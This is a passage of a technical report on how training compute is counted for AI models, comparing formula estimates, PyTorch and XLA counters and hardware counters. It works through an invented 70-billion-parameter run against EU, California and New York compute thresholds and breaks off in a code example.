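# Counting the operations in an AI training run: compiler estimates and formulas compared with hardware counters

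## What is counted, and the places where it can be counted

Training a large AI model consists almost entirely of arithmetic, mostly matrix multiplication. The total number of operations is the most common single measure of a training run's size. Some laws set thresholds in this unit, so a developer's legal duties can depend on the total. An outside inspector needs a total that someone other than the developer can check. Engineers use the same figure to see how much of their expensive hardware is doing useful work.

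A developer either calculates the number of operations in a training run, from the model's design or from the program, or infers it from counters built into the chips. The results can differ by a third even when nobody has made a mistake.

This report uses an invented training run as its example throughout. The model is a dense transformer, the standard design for language models. "Dense" means that the model uses all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to process every token (a word or a piece of one). The model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which means that each token passes through the layers as a list of 8,192 numbers. Its context, the length of text it processes at once, is also 8,192 tokens. The run trains the model on 18 trillion tokens in the 16-bit BF16 number format, using 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips.

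### The cost of one matrix multiplication

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the rate, in operations per second. Papers also use "FLOPS" for either the count or the rate.

Multiplying a matrix with 2 rows and 3 columns by one with 3 rows and 2 columns gives a product with 2 × 2 = 4 entries. Each entry comes from one row of the left matrix and one column of the right. If the row is (1, 2, 3) and the column is (4, 5, 6), the entry is 1×4 + 2×5 + 3×6 = 32. A chip computes this by starting a running sum at zero and doing three multiply-adds, which bring the sum to 4, then 14, then 32. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so one entry takes 6 and all four take 24. In general, an M×K matrix times a K×N matrix gives MN entries, each requiring K multiply-adds. The total is MNK multiply-adds,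 or 2MNK FLOP, which is the rule in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. This count includes adding the first term of each entry to zero, which is unnecessary. Leaving out those additions would reduce the small example from 24 operations to 20, but the difference is negligible when K is in the thousands.

Operation counts from different sources can differ by a factor of two, so it is worth checking how each one counts a multiply-add. Hardware usually performs a multiply-add as a single instruction, and according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some profilers count it as one FLOP. Chip makers usually count it as two in their peak rates.

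A typical multiplication in the invented run takes one sequence of 8,192 tokens, one row per token, and multiplies it by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of parameters. This requires 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 trillion, FLOP. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives a 16-bit peak of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s for the H100. At that rate, one chip would need 1.1 milliseconds for the multiplication.

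### Forward, backward, and forward again

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model runs a batch of text through its layers in order and predicts each next token. A K×N parameter matrix holds KN parameters, and multiplying one token's row by it takes 2KN operations, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

The backward pass then computes how the prediction error would change with each parameter. It goes through the layers in reverse and requires two products for each parameter matrix, where the forward pass required one. Multiplying the layer's inputs by the incoming error signal gives the gradient used to adjust the parameters. Multiplying the error signal by the parameters gives the error signal for the preceding layer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates from the matrix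 shapes that each product again takes 2MNK FLOP. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6. The ratio is lower for the first layer, which can skip the second product because no layer precedes it.

Each step ends with one update of the parameters. This update takes a handful of operations per parameter, compared with six per parameter for every token in the batch, so most estimates leave it out. For the invented run, 6 × 70 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This rough figure omits the products in the attention mechanism that combine tokens with each other, since they involve no parameters.

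The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and there are usually too many to keep. For a batch of 4 million tokens in a 64-layer model of width 8,192, How To Scale Your Model estimates that they take up 84 terabytes. By the same rule of thumb, a single sequence in the invented run would take about 215 gigabytes, which is more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. Developers therefore often use activation recomputation, also known as gradient checkpointing, in which they keep a few activations, discard the rest, and rerun parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them.

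Full recomputation keeps only the inputs to each layer, or to a group of layers, and adds a whole extra forward pass. A training step then requires about as much arithmetic as four forward passes, instead of three. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports that this increased the combined time of the forward and backward passes from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds for one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes repeating only the part of attention that takes a lot of memory and little arithmetic, which adds 2.7% to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6% for the larger MT-NLG. Both models had contexts of 2,048 tokens, which is short compared with their widths. The same formulas would give about 14% for the invented run, where context and width are equal.

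### From a line of code to the chip

In the model's source code, the 1.1-trillion-FLOP multiplication is a single line, such as `y = x @ w`. The operations can be counted from this line, or before anyone has written it, because the model's design determines the sizes of both matrices. The result is a formula estimate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a current example, which is six times the number of parameters active for each token. Such an estimate does not depend on what happens on the machines, so it is easy to check but limited in what it can show.

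When the program runs, a framework such as PyTorch turns the line into an operation on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with definite shapes. A framework counter works at this point. PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* intercepts each operation as the program issues it, reads the shapes and applies a formula registered for that kind of operation, 2MNK in this case. Although the counter is active while training runs, it calculates its output without any information from the chip. An operation without a formula adds zero, however long the chip spends on it, unless it breaks down into operations that have one. The counter can also include work the chip hasn't done, because under the default settings it counts kernels written in the Triton language without running them. Epoch AI found that profilers can be very inaccurate in both directions and advises caution with them.

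Many programs also pass through a compiler, which rewrites the operations before any of them run. JAX, a framework from Google, traces the Python function into an internal representation and translates that into a language called StableHLO. The XLA compiler then produces an executable, which is one compiled version of the program for particular tensor shapes and a particular type of chip. Between compilation and execution, a developer can read the compiler estimate with `cost_analysis()['flops']`. JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* gives the example of a function that doubles x and adds y, for which the estimate is 2.0, for one multiplication and one addition. (The inputs are whole numbers, so neither is strictly a floating-point operation.) If x is fixed at 7 in advance, JAX replaces the multiplication with the constant 14. Compiler estimates can thus reflect changes that are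 invisible in the source code. But JAX's developers offer very limited guarantees for the figure and warn that it could be different the next day.

The accelerator does this work by running compiled routines called kernels. For matrix multiplication on NVIDIA hardware, frameworks usually call a kernel from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, and the kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles. The example product has 2,048 tiles of 256 × 128, which the H100's 132 multiprocessors compute on their matrix units, the Tensor Cores.

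Hardware counters tally events at this level. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its data-centre monitoring tool, lists a metric for the fraction of cycles in which the tensor pipe was active, averaged over an interval. The metric doesn't include a FLOP count or the name of a kernel. At 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, each multiprocessor would be busy for about 2.03 million cycles on the example product. Multiplying those two figures by the number of multiprocessors gives the total of 1.1 trillion operations. A hardware total is therefore also partly calculated, but from measured activity on the chip.

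### Model operations and executed operations

For this product, a calculated count should match the number of operations the chip executes, because 8,192 divides evenly by both sides of the tile. Adding a single token gives the left-hand matrix 8,193 rows and increases the number of necessary operations by 0.012%. With the same tiles, however, the kernel needs a 33rd row of tiles, almost all of it padding. The chip computes on padding as it does on real data, so it executes 3.1% more operations. NVIDIA gives a more extreme example with small matrices, in which 0.39% more necessary operations lead to 1.5 times as many executed ones.

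Model operations are the operations that the model's mathematics requires for its training data. Executed operations are all the operations the chips' arithmetic units carried out. The two counts differ by padding, recomputation and discarded work. For example, if a machine fails and the run resumes from a copy saved two hours earlier, the repeated two hours of work add to the executed operations but not to the model operations, because the finished model has still learned from 18 trillion tokens.

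A formula usually estimates model operations, while hardware counters measure executed operations. Framework counters and compiler estimates count something between the two. They can include recomputation, because the repeated operations are part of the program, but not the padding that a library kernel adds inside its tiles.

A figure labeled "hardware FLOPs" may come from a formula rather than a hardware counter. Korthikanti and colleagues define hardware FLOPs, in contrast to model FLOPs, as the operations actually performed on the hardware, but they calculate both figures from formulas. Their hardware formula adds a term for the repeated attention products and has no term for padding. An auditor who sees "hardware FLOPs" in a report should ask whether the figure was read from a counter.

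Utilization, the usual way of reporting efficiency, needs the same care. MFU, model FLOPs utilization, is the number of model operations per second divided by the chip's peak rate. It combines a measured time with a calculated number of operations. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates the operations from the model's architecture for GPU runs and takes them from XLA's records for runs on TPUs, Google's chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports MFU for training with 4-bit numbers but uses the 16-bit peak rate, and it warns that the result does not show how busy the Tensor Cores were.

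*Innata-0* (2026), a report on a robot-control system, gives an MFU of 25.28% for one of its training runs, or 31.04% including the forward pass of a video encoder whose parameters stay fixed. Both figures exclude recomputation and padding, and the report labels them as analytical estimates, not hardware-counter measurements. The label is correct, and the figures are less precise than their two decimal places imply, because the operation counts come from one portion of each step on one GPU, multiplied by four.

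Overall FLOP utilization (OFU) is an estimate of the same ratio based on hardware counters. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA take the share of cycles in which the matrix units were busy and adjust it for clock speed. OFU includes all matrix-unit work, so recomputation and padding tend to raise it above MFU.

Multiplying MFU by the peak rate, the number of chips and the running time gives the total model operations, and the same calculation with OFU gives an estimate of the total executed operations. If a developer hasn't published its utilization, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models. Published figures depend on the period they cover. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining but 18% averaged over all executed steps, because the run was slow to warm up after restarts.

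Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run with a reported MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for images and video on 256 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The training framework's formula had left out full activation recomputation, and including it raised the reported MFU to 33%, which they present as a correction. But Korthikanti and colleagues define MFU to exclude recomputation. By that definition, the omission was not an error, and the 33% figure is an estimate of executed operations, not MFU.

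## Deciding which operations belong in the total

The rough total for the invented run, 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaves out activation recomputation. Full recomputation adds a third, bringing the total to about 1.01 × 10²⁵. Both figures are correct for the operations they include. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents. The invented run exceeds this threshold only if recomputation is counted, so choosing between the totals requires a rule that specifies which operations to include.

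The EU's rule is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), document C(2025) 5045. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

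The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines, so an auditor should check which version applies. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update from the end of July 2026, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. Neither date matches the Commission's page, and the update describes no change to the counting rules.

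### What the Commission includes

The Commission uses two totals. The smaller one includes only compute (computing work, in FLOP) that directly contributes to parameter updates. It helps to decide whether a model is "general-purpose", for which the main test is 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, developers need the cumulative total, which includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

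Pretraining and fine-tuning belong in the cumulative total. The Commission treats later development by the same developer as part of the same model, so the total can keep growing after release. If a developer merges the weights (the trained parameters) of several models, or starts from an existing model's weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too.

The cumulative total also includes the operations used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, including the rejected ones, because it needed them to find the 10. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the 10 trillion tokens takes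 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times as much as training a model of the same size on the 1 trillion it keeps. This would add almost a fifth to the rough total for the invented run.

All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so a 4-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. Chips that support both can do more 4-bit multiplications per second, which means a developer that switches to a smaller number format saves time but doesn't reduce its total.

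### What developers may leave out

The Commission lists several kinds of compute that developers may leave out of the total, including activation recomputation. The developer in the example at the start of this section may therefore report 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Because the exclusion is optional, another developer could include recomputation for an identical run and report 1.01 × 10²⁵ without breaking the rule.

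Developers may also leave out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because these only diagnose the model. They may also exclude exploratory research that helps the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data. If a developer generates a batch of data and keeps a tenth of it, the whole batch counts, including the rejected samples, but a developer who discards the whole batch after a failed experiment need not count any of it. An auditor would need records of what happened to each batch.

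The total also excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers during fine-tuning. The Commission doesn't mention the compute used to run these models, but under the general rule it probably belongs in the total, because the scores are used directly in parameter updates.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, the parent. The developer need not count the compute that trained the parent. The total for a small model distilled from the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model could therefore leave out the larger model's 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the total for a model that started from its weights would have to include them. The compute used to generate the smaller model's training text still appears to count under the rule on synthetic data, unless the text is public.

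The European Commission's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), excluded activities before the large pretraining run, including small test runs and hyperparameter tuning, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate. Under the final version, whether an activity counts depends on how it contributes to the model rather than when it takes place. A tuning run that shows engineers which learning rate to use probably remains excluded. An automated search that passes its settings straight to the main run is harder to classify, because no one learns from the results before the main run uses them.

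### The two methods in the annex

Developers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the Commission describes two. The one it calls "hardware-based" uses the formula

C = N · L · H · U

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of GPUs or other chips, L is how long the developer used them, in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilization, as a fraction of that peak. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If there are several types of chip, H is a weighted average.

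Despite its name, this method doesn't require a reading from a hardware counter. N times L is the GPU time, which a developer can take from a cloud bill, H comes from a data sheet, and U may be an assumption. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model, "Model B", is trained for 200,000 GPU hours on A100 chips. With a peak rate of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, the total is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold for general-purpose models. At 30% utilization, which Epoch AI suggests for language models, the total would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. The Commission also assumes 50% utilization for a language model, "Model H".

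The Commission also doesn't define utilization, and the choice of definition changes what the total covers. A developer that uses OFU and wants to exclude recomputation has to subtract it. MFU is the number of model operations divided by N · L · H. If a developer calculates those operations from a formula and enters the resulting MFU as U, then N, L and H cancel out. The "hardware-based" total is then the formula's own result, so the match between them is no evidence that either is correct.

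The peak rate and the utilization must also refer to the same number format. If a developer reports MFU for 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, as in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, it has to multiply that MFU by the 16-bit peak to recover the number of operations. The consultation draft called for averaging H across number formats as well as chip types, but the final version mentions only chip types.

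The other method is "architecture-based". In its general form, the developer multiplies the number of full passes (a forward and a backward pass together) by the operations in each. For some large, dense language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the rough total for the invented run. D includes repeats: in one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens.

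In the draft, P in this formula was the number of parameters active in each forward pass, which allowed for mixture-of-experts models, where each token uses only some of the parameters. In the final version, P is the total number of parameters, and the formula is only for dense models. Applying it to a mixture-of-experts model would overstate the number of operations, so the developer of such a model needs the general form.

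The other detail is the definition of "large", which is meant to ensure that the attention products are negligible but doesn't. It requires a model to have significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For the invented run, one twelfth of the context is 683, and the model has 70 billion parameters. Practically any language model would pass, including ones with substantial attention work, because that work depends on how the context compares with the model's width, not with its number of parameters.

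### The 30% margin

In the developer's best judgement, the estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because developers often have to make the estimate before training is complete. The draft was stricter and accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. In return for the wider margin, the Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

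A report of 7.6 × 10²⁴ for the invented run would be acceptable if the true total were anywhere from 5.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴. The top of this range is just below the 10²⁵ threshold. If the reported figure were 7.7 × 10²⁴ or higher, the true total could be above the threshold and the report would still be accurate by the Commission's standard.

The margin doesn't raise the threshold, however. Developers should estimate the cumulative total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they reached it. If it is below, they must keep monitoring their compute use and notify the Commission once they can reasonably foresee that the total is likely to cross the threshold. A developer with an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴ may therefore still have to notify the Commission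 later.

Given the margin, a 20% gap between two totals isn't in itself a sign of misreporting. An auditor can learn more from the documented assumptions, which show whether the gap comes from imprecise measurement or from a category of work that one side left out.

### Steps rolled back after a crash

The annex contains nothing about whether steps count if the developer loses them in a crash and has to repeat them.

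There is a reasonable case for leaving out training steps lost to a crash. The general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the lost steps contributed nothing to the finished model. Rejected synthetic samples count because the developer needed them to select the good ones, but the lost steps served no such purpose. The case for including them is that the Commission wants the total to cover any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The lost steps did update the parameters, even though the updates didn't last, and the list of exclusions doesn't mention them.

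The choice of method can determine, without anyone noticing, whether lost steps are counted. In the hardware-based formula, L is the total duration of use, which includes the time spent on lost steps. If U is an average over the same period and covers all the steps executed, the total includes the lost steps. A developer that uses 6PD and sets D to the 18 trillion tokens in the training plan leaves them out. Excluding them seems the better reading, but it is safest to report them as a separate item. The annex has no provision on padding either, so it is safest to report that separately too.

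### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). New York's RAISE Act now uses the same threshold. Both states add the operations used in later training or fine-tuning of an existing foundation model to those from the original training run (Davis Polk, 2026).

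The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definition in the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses only the number of operations. Developers can already register through a portal the state opened in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

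Both states impose the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the number of operations is only part of the test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York previously defined these large developers by their compute.

The invented run is about 13 times too small for either law to apply under any counting rule. For a run ten times larger, the counting rule would decide whether it crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, because it would total 7.6 × 10²⁵ model operations, or 1.01 × 10²⁶ if full recomputation counts. Neither state has a list of exclusions like the Commission's. Both laws refer to the quantity of computing power used in training, which most naturally means everything the chips executed. But developers usually plan and report their runs with formulas for model operations, and a court might accept that practice. A developer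 close to the threshold would be prudent to use the higher figure.

California's legislature also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, according to an Assembly analysis of the bill. An official answer on which operations count is more likely in New York, where a new state office will have the power to make rules.

### The case for a standard method

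*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that regulators need standard methods for estimating training compute. It recommends using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This works only if the totals are comparable. Otherwise, a developer that counts recomputation could rank above one that did more training but didn't count it. The study also suggests comparing hardware-based and formula-based totals to check what developers declare, but a mismatch is hard to interpret unless both totals cover the same operations.

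The study proposes counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria. Under this wording, rolled-back steps probably would not count, because the deployed model contains none of their updates.

A detailed standard could become outdated quickly. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, and that most developers of reasoning models had published little about their training methods. The Commission also expects its list of exclusions to change. A developer that records each kind of work separately can recalculate the total when a rule changes.

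The table below compares the rules as of December 2026. "Not stated" means the rule has no specific provision for that kind of work.

| Kind of work | EU annex (cumulative total, 10²⁵) | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Included | Included |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Included | Included |
| Training of an existing model used as the starting point | Included | Included |
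| Training of models merged into the final one | Included | Not stated |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, with rejected samples | Included | Not stated |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | May be left out | Not stated |
| Activation recomputation | May be left out | Not stated |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | May be left out | Not stated |
| Failed exploratory experiments | May be left out | Not stated |
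| Training of reward models and other auxiliary models | May be left out | Not stated |
| Training of the parent model in distillation | May be left out | Not stated |
| Steps rolled back after a crash | Not stated | Not stated |
| Padding | Not stated | Not stated |
| Low-precision floating-point operations | Included, with equal weight | Included, no weighting stated |
| Integer operations | Not stated | Included |

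## Calculating the total from the model's design

A developer can calculate a run's model operations before buying chips, using only the model's dimensions and the planned number of training tokens. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, omits the attention operations that don't involve parameters. Including them raises the total for the invented run from 7.56 × 10²⁴ to about 8.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

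### Six operations per parameter per token

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) count the parameters in a standard transformer layer of width w. Attention has four w × w matrices. Three produce a query, a key and a value for each token, and the fourth combines the results. The feed-forward part has one matrix that expands each token's w numbers to 4w and another that reduces them back to w. The layer therefore has 4w² + 8w² = 12w² parameters. Eighty layers of width 8,192 have 64 billion parameters, so the invented model, with 70 billion, must have wider feed-forward parts than the standard, a large vocabulary, or both.

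Training requires three products for each parameter matrix W, at 2 operations per parameter per token each. If the matrix X holds the tokens' activations and G the error signal from the backward pass, the products are:

- XW, the output of the forward pass
- GWᵀ, the error signal for the preceding layer
- XᵀG, the gradient for the parameters

The forward and backward passes together take 6 operations per parameter per token. For the invented model, the forward pass takes 140 billion operations per token and the backward pass takes 280 billion, for a total of 420 billion. Over 18 trillion tokens, that comes to 7.56 × 10²⁴ operations.

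Hobbhahn checked the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass operations in an early experiment for Epoch AI, using 13 image classifiers on a P100 GPU. The backward pass took twice as many operations for convolutions and ordinary matrix layers, and the same number for simple functions such as ReLU. The measurements needed cleaning first, because the profiler had counted one operation 16 times and missed others.

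The factor of 6 applies when training adjusts every parameter. If a developer freezes a layer during fine-tuning, training skips XᵀG for that layer and its factor falls to 4. The factor falls to 2 if no earlier layer is being trained either, because the error signal then doesn't have to pass back through the frozen layer.

### Which parameters to count

Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) includes them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. Neither choice is quite right, because the input and output of the model need different amounts of computation. At the input, the model looks up one row of a table per token, with no matrix multiplication. At the output, it multiplies each token's numbers by a matrix of the same size to get a score for every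 word in the vocabulary, which takes the full 6 operations per parameter.

With a vocabulary of 128,000, each of these matrices would have about 1 billion parameters in the invented model. Counting the input table as a matrix multiplication would add only 1.5% to the total. The difference is larger for small models, in which these matrices hold a larger share of the parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites the omission of embeddings as a main reason the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies found different scaling exponents.

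Whether embeddings are counted could also affect a model's legal classification. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language model has 600 million parameters and is trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If a quarter of those parameters were embeddings and the developer left them out, the result would be 9.7 × 10²², just under the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission prevents this by defining P as the total number of parameters.

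### The attention term

In each layer, attention compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens in its context and then uses the resulting scores to take a weighted sum of their values. If a token attends to all c tokens in the context, the comparison takes 2wc operations and the weighted sum another 2wc. Language models use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. On average this is half the context, so the cost for the forward pass is 2wc per token per layer, the same as the context term in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The backward pass again doubles it, and the full estimate becomes

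C ≈ 6PD + 6 · layers · w · c · D

For the invented run, the second term is 6 × 80 × 8,192 × 8,192, or 32 billion operations per token. Over 18 trillion tokens this comes to 5.8 × 10²³, which is 7.7% of the first term.

Some formulas count the whole context, including the half that causal attention masks out, so they have 12 in place of the second 6, which would give 8.72 × 10²⁴ for the invented run. Two competent engineers can therefore get totals that differ by 7% for the same model, and they can settle the difference by checking whether each formula assumes causal attention. In models whose layers attend only to a short sliding window, the window's length replaces c and the factor is close to 12, because most tokens have a full window behind them.

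### When the attention term is negligible

Dividing the attention term by 6PD, and using 12w² parameters per layer, leaves a simple ratio:

attention term / 6PD = c / 12w

Kaplan and colleagues therefore call the attention term a relatively small fraction of the total when the model's width is larger than one twelfth of the context length. This understates attention's share near the boundary, where the two terms are equal and attention accounts for half of all operations. The understatement didn't affect their own estimates, because they mainly studied models far wider than one twelfth of their 1,024-token contexts.

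The Commission cites Kaplan and colleagues for the 6PD formula, so the footnote's ineffective test for "large" models is probably a misstatement of this condition that uses the number of *parameters* instead of the width. Under the original condition, the attention term exceeds 6PD above about 98,000 tokens for a standard model of the same width.

The table shows what would happen if the whole invented run used a longer context.

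| Context (tokens) | Attention term (FLOP) | Attention term / 6PD | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 8% | 8.14 × 10²⁴ |
| 32,768 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 31% | 9.88 × 10²⁴ |
| 131,072 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 123% | 1.68 × 10²⁵ |

At 32,768 tokens, a developer that reported only 6PD would pass the test in the footnote but fall outside the Commission's 30% margin. At 131,072 tokens, it would report 7.56 × 10²⁴ operations for a run well above the 10²⁵ threshold.

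Developers often reserve long contexts for the end of training, which makes the error much smaller. If only the last 500 billion tokens of the invented run used the longest context, the total would rise by about 3%. One can apply the formula to each stage separately, using that stage's context length and token count. Some research on long contexts still uses the short version. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), which deals with extending the context of Llama-2 models, estimates compute as 6 × parameters × tokens.

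### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks called experts replace the feed-forward part of a layer. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the number of operations per token, so P in the formula has to be the number of *active* parameters, the ones that process a given token.

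Suppose two thirds of the invented model's parameters were in its feed-forward parts, and the developer replaced each part with 16 experts of the same size, with each token using only one of them. The model would have 770 billion parameters, with about 70 billion active for each token. The correct total would barely change, but using all the parameters in 6PD would give 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times the correct figure.

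The active parameters include the chosen experts and everything that every token passes through, such as the attention matrices and the router. With 16 experts the router is negligible. But Kladny, Mordig and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts*, study models with many tiny experts, in some cases more than a million, where routing can dominate the computation. A plain router compares each token with one vector per expert, so a million experts and a width of 1,024 would require about 2 billion operations per token in each mixture-of-experts layer.

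Their own method avoids most of these comparisons by keeping shortlists of promising experts. After each parameter update, it rebuilds the shortlists by scanning all the experts. The number of operations in this scan doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so they can't be counted with a formula of the type "operations per token × tokens". A developer would have to add a separate term for each update.

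### Layers that reuse their parameters

The formula also fails for designs that use the same parameter many times per input. A convolution slides a small filter over an image. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has only 36,864 parameters (ignoring biases). To produce a 224 × 224 output, the layer applies all of them at 50,176 positions, which takes 3.7 billion operations for the forward pass alone.

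*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all repeatedly apply the same small network to their immediate neighbours. One in the paper has about 10,000 parameters and solves mazes on a 201 × 201 grid in 13,000 steps, using a reported 11.8 trillion FLOP per maze. That total can't be estimated from the parameter count alone, but multiplying 2 operations by the number of parameters, cells and steps gives 10.5 trillion, which is reasonably close given the rounded parameter count. The principle behind 6PD therefore still holds, provided that D is the number of times the model applies each parameter.

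### How PyTorch's counter works

A framework counter automates the tedious work of deriving a formula for every kind of layer. PyTorch's FlopCounterMode looks up each operation in its registry of formulas and applies the formula to the tensor shapes. If the registry has no formula, PyTorch tries to break the operation down into simpler ones, and the counter looks up each of these. Any operation that still has no formula runs as usual but adds nothing to the total.

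By May 2026, the registry in PyTorch's source code listed 21 operations, all variants of matrix multiplication, convolution or attention. Most elementwise work, such as additions, activation functions, normalization and the arithmetic of the parameter update, counts as zero, which makes little difference for a large transformer.

Missing formulas for custom kernels can matter far more. Mixture-of-experts layers commonly use a grouped matrix multiplication, which handles a different number of tokens for each expert in one call, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grouped_mm*. The PyTorch registry from July 2026 still had no formula for it. Unless PyTorch can break the call down, the counter would omit the experts' multiplications, which make up most of the computation in many of these models.

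The PyTorch counter can also overcount. Its attention formulas ignore causal masking, as documented in a comment in the source code, and count the full context. They also count seven attention products instead of the six in the derivation above, because efficient attention kernels don't store the scores from the forward pass and have to compute them again in the backward pass. The attention term becomes 14 × layers × width × context per token, instead of 6 times the same product. For the invented run, with no other recomputation, the counter would report about 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 9% above the formula estimate. Part of the difference is activation recomputation, which the Commission lets developers leave out.

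The July version also supports FlexAttention, an interface for custom attention patterns. For these patterns, the developer can supply a "sparsity hint", a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the count by that proportion. The counter uses the hint without checking it, so anyone auditing the total needs to see it too.

The counter automatically includes activation recomputation if the developer has switched it on. *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, the forum post that introduced the original version, gave this as one of its aims. That version added 30 to 40 microseconds to each operation, which is too slow for constant use in production, so the practical approach is to count one training step and multiply by the number of steps.

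An auditor may not need the hardware. In the same thread, a PyTorch developer confirmed that the counter should work with "fake" tensors, which have shapes but no contents. Someone could then count the operations in one step of a 70-billion-parameter model on an ordinary computer. But if the program packs sequences of different lengths together, fake tensors don't contain the lengths, and the counter treats every sequence as having the maximum length.

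### Registering a missing formula

A developer can add a formula for a custom operation. The example below is for an invented operation, `expert_mm`, which multiplies each token by the matrix of its assigned expert:

```python
import torch
from torch.utils import flop_counter

@flop_counter.register_flop_formula(torch.ops.moe.expert_mm)
def expert_mm_flops(x_shape, w_shape, *args, out_shape=None, **kwargs):
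    t, k = x_shape       # t = token-expert pairs
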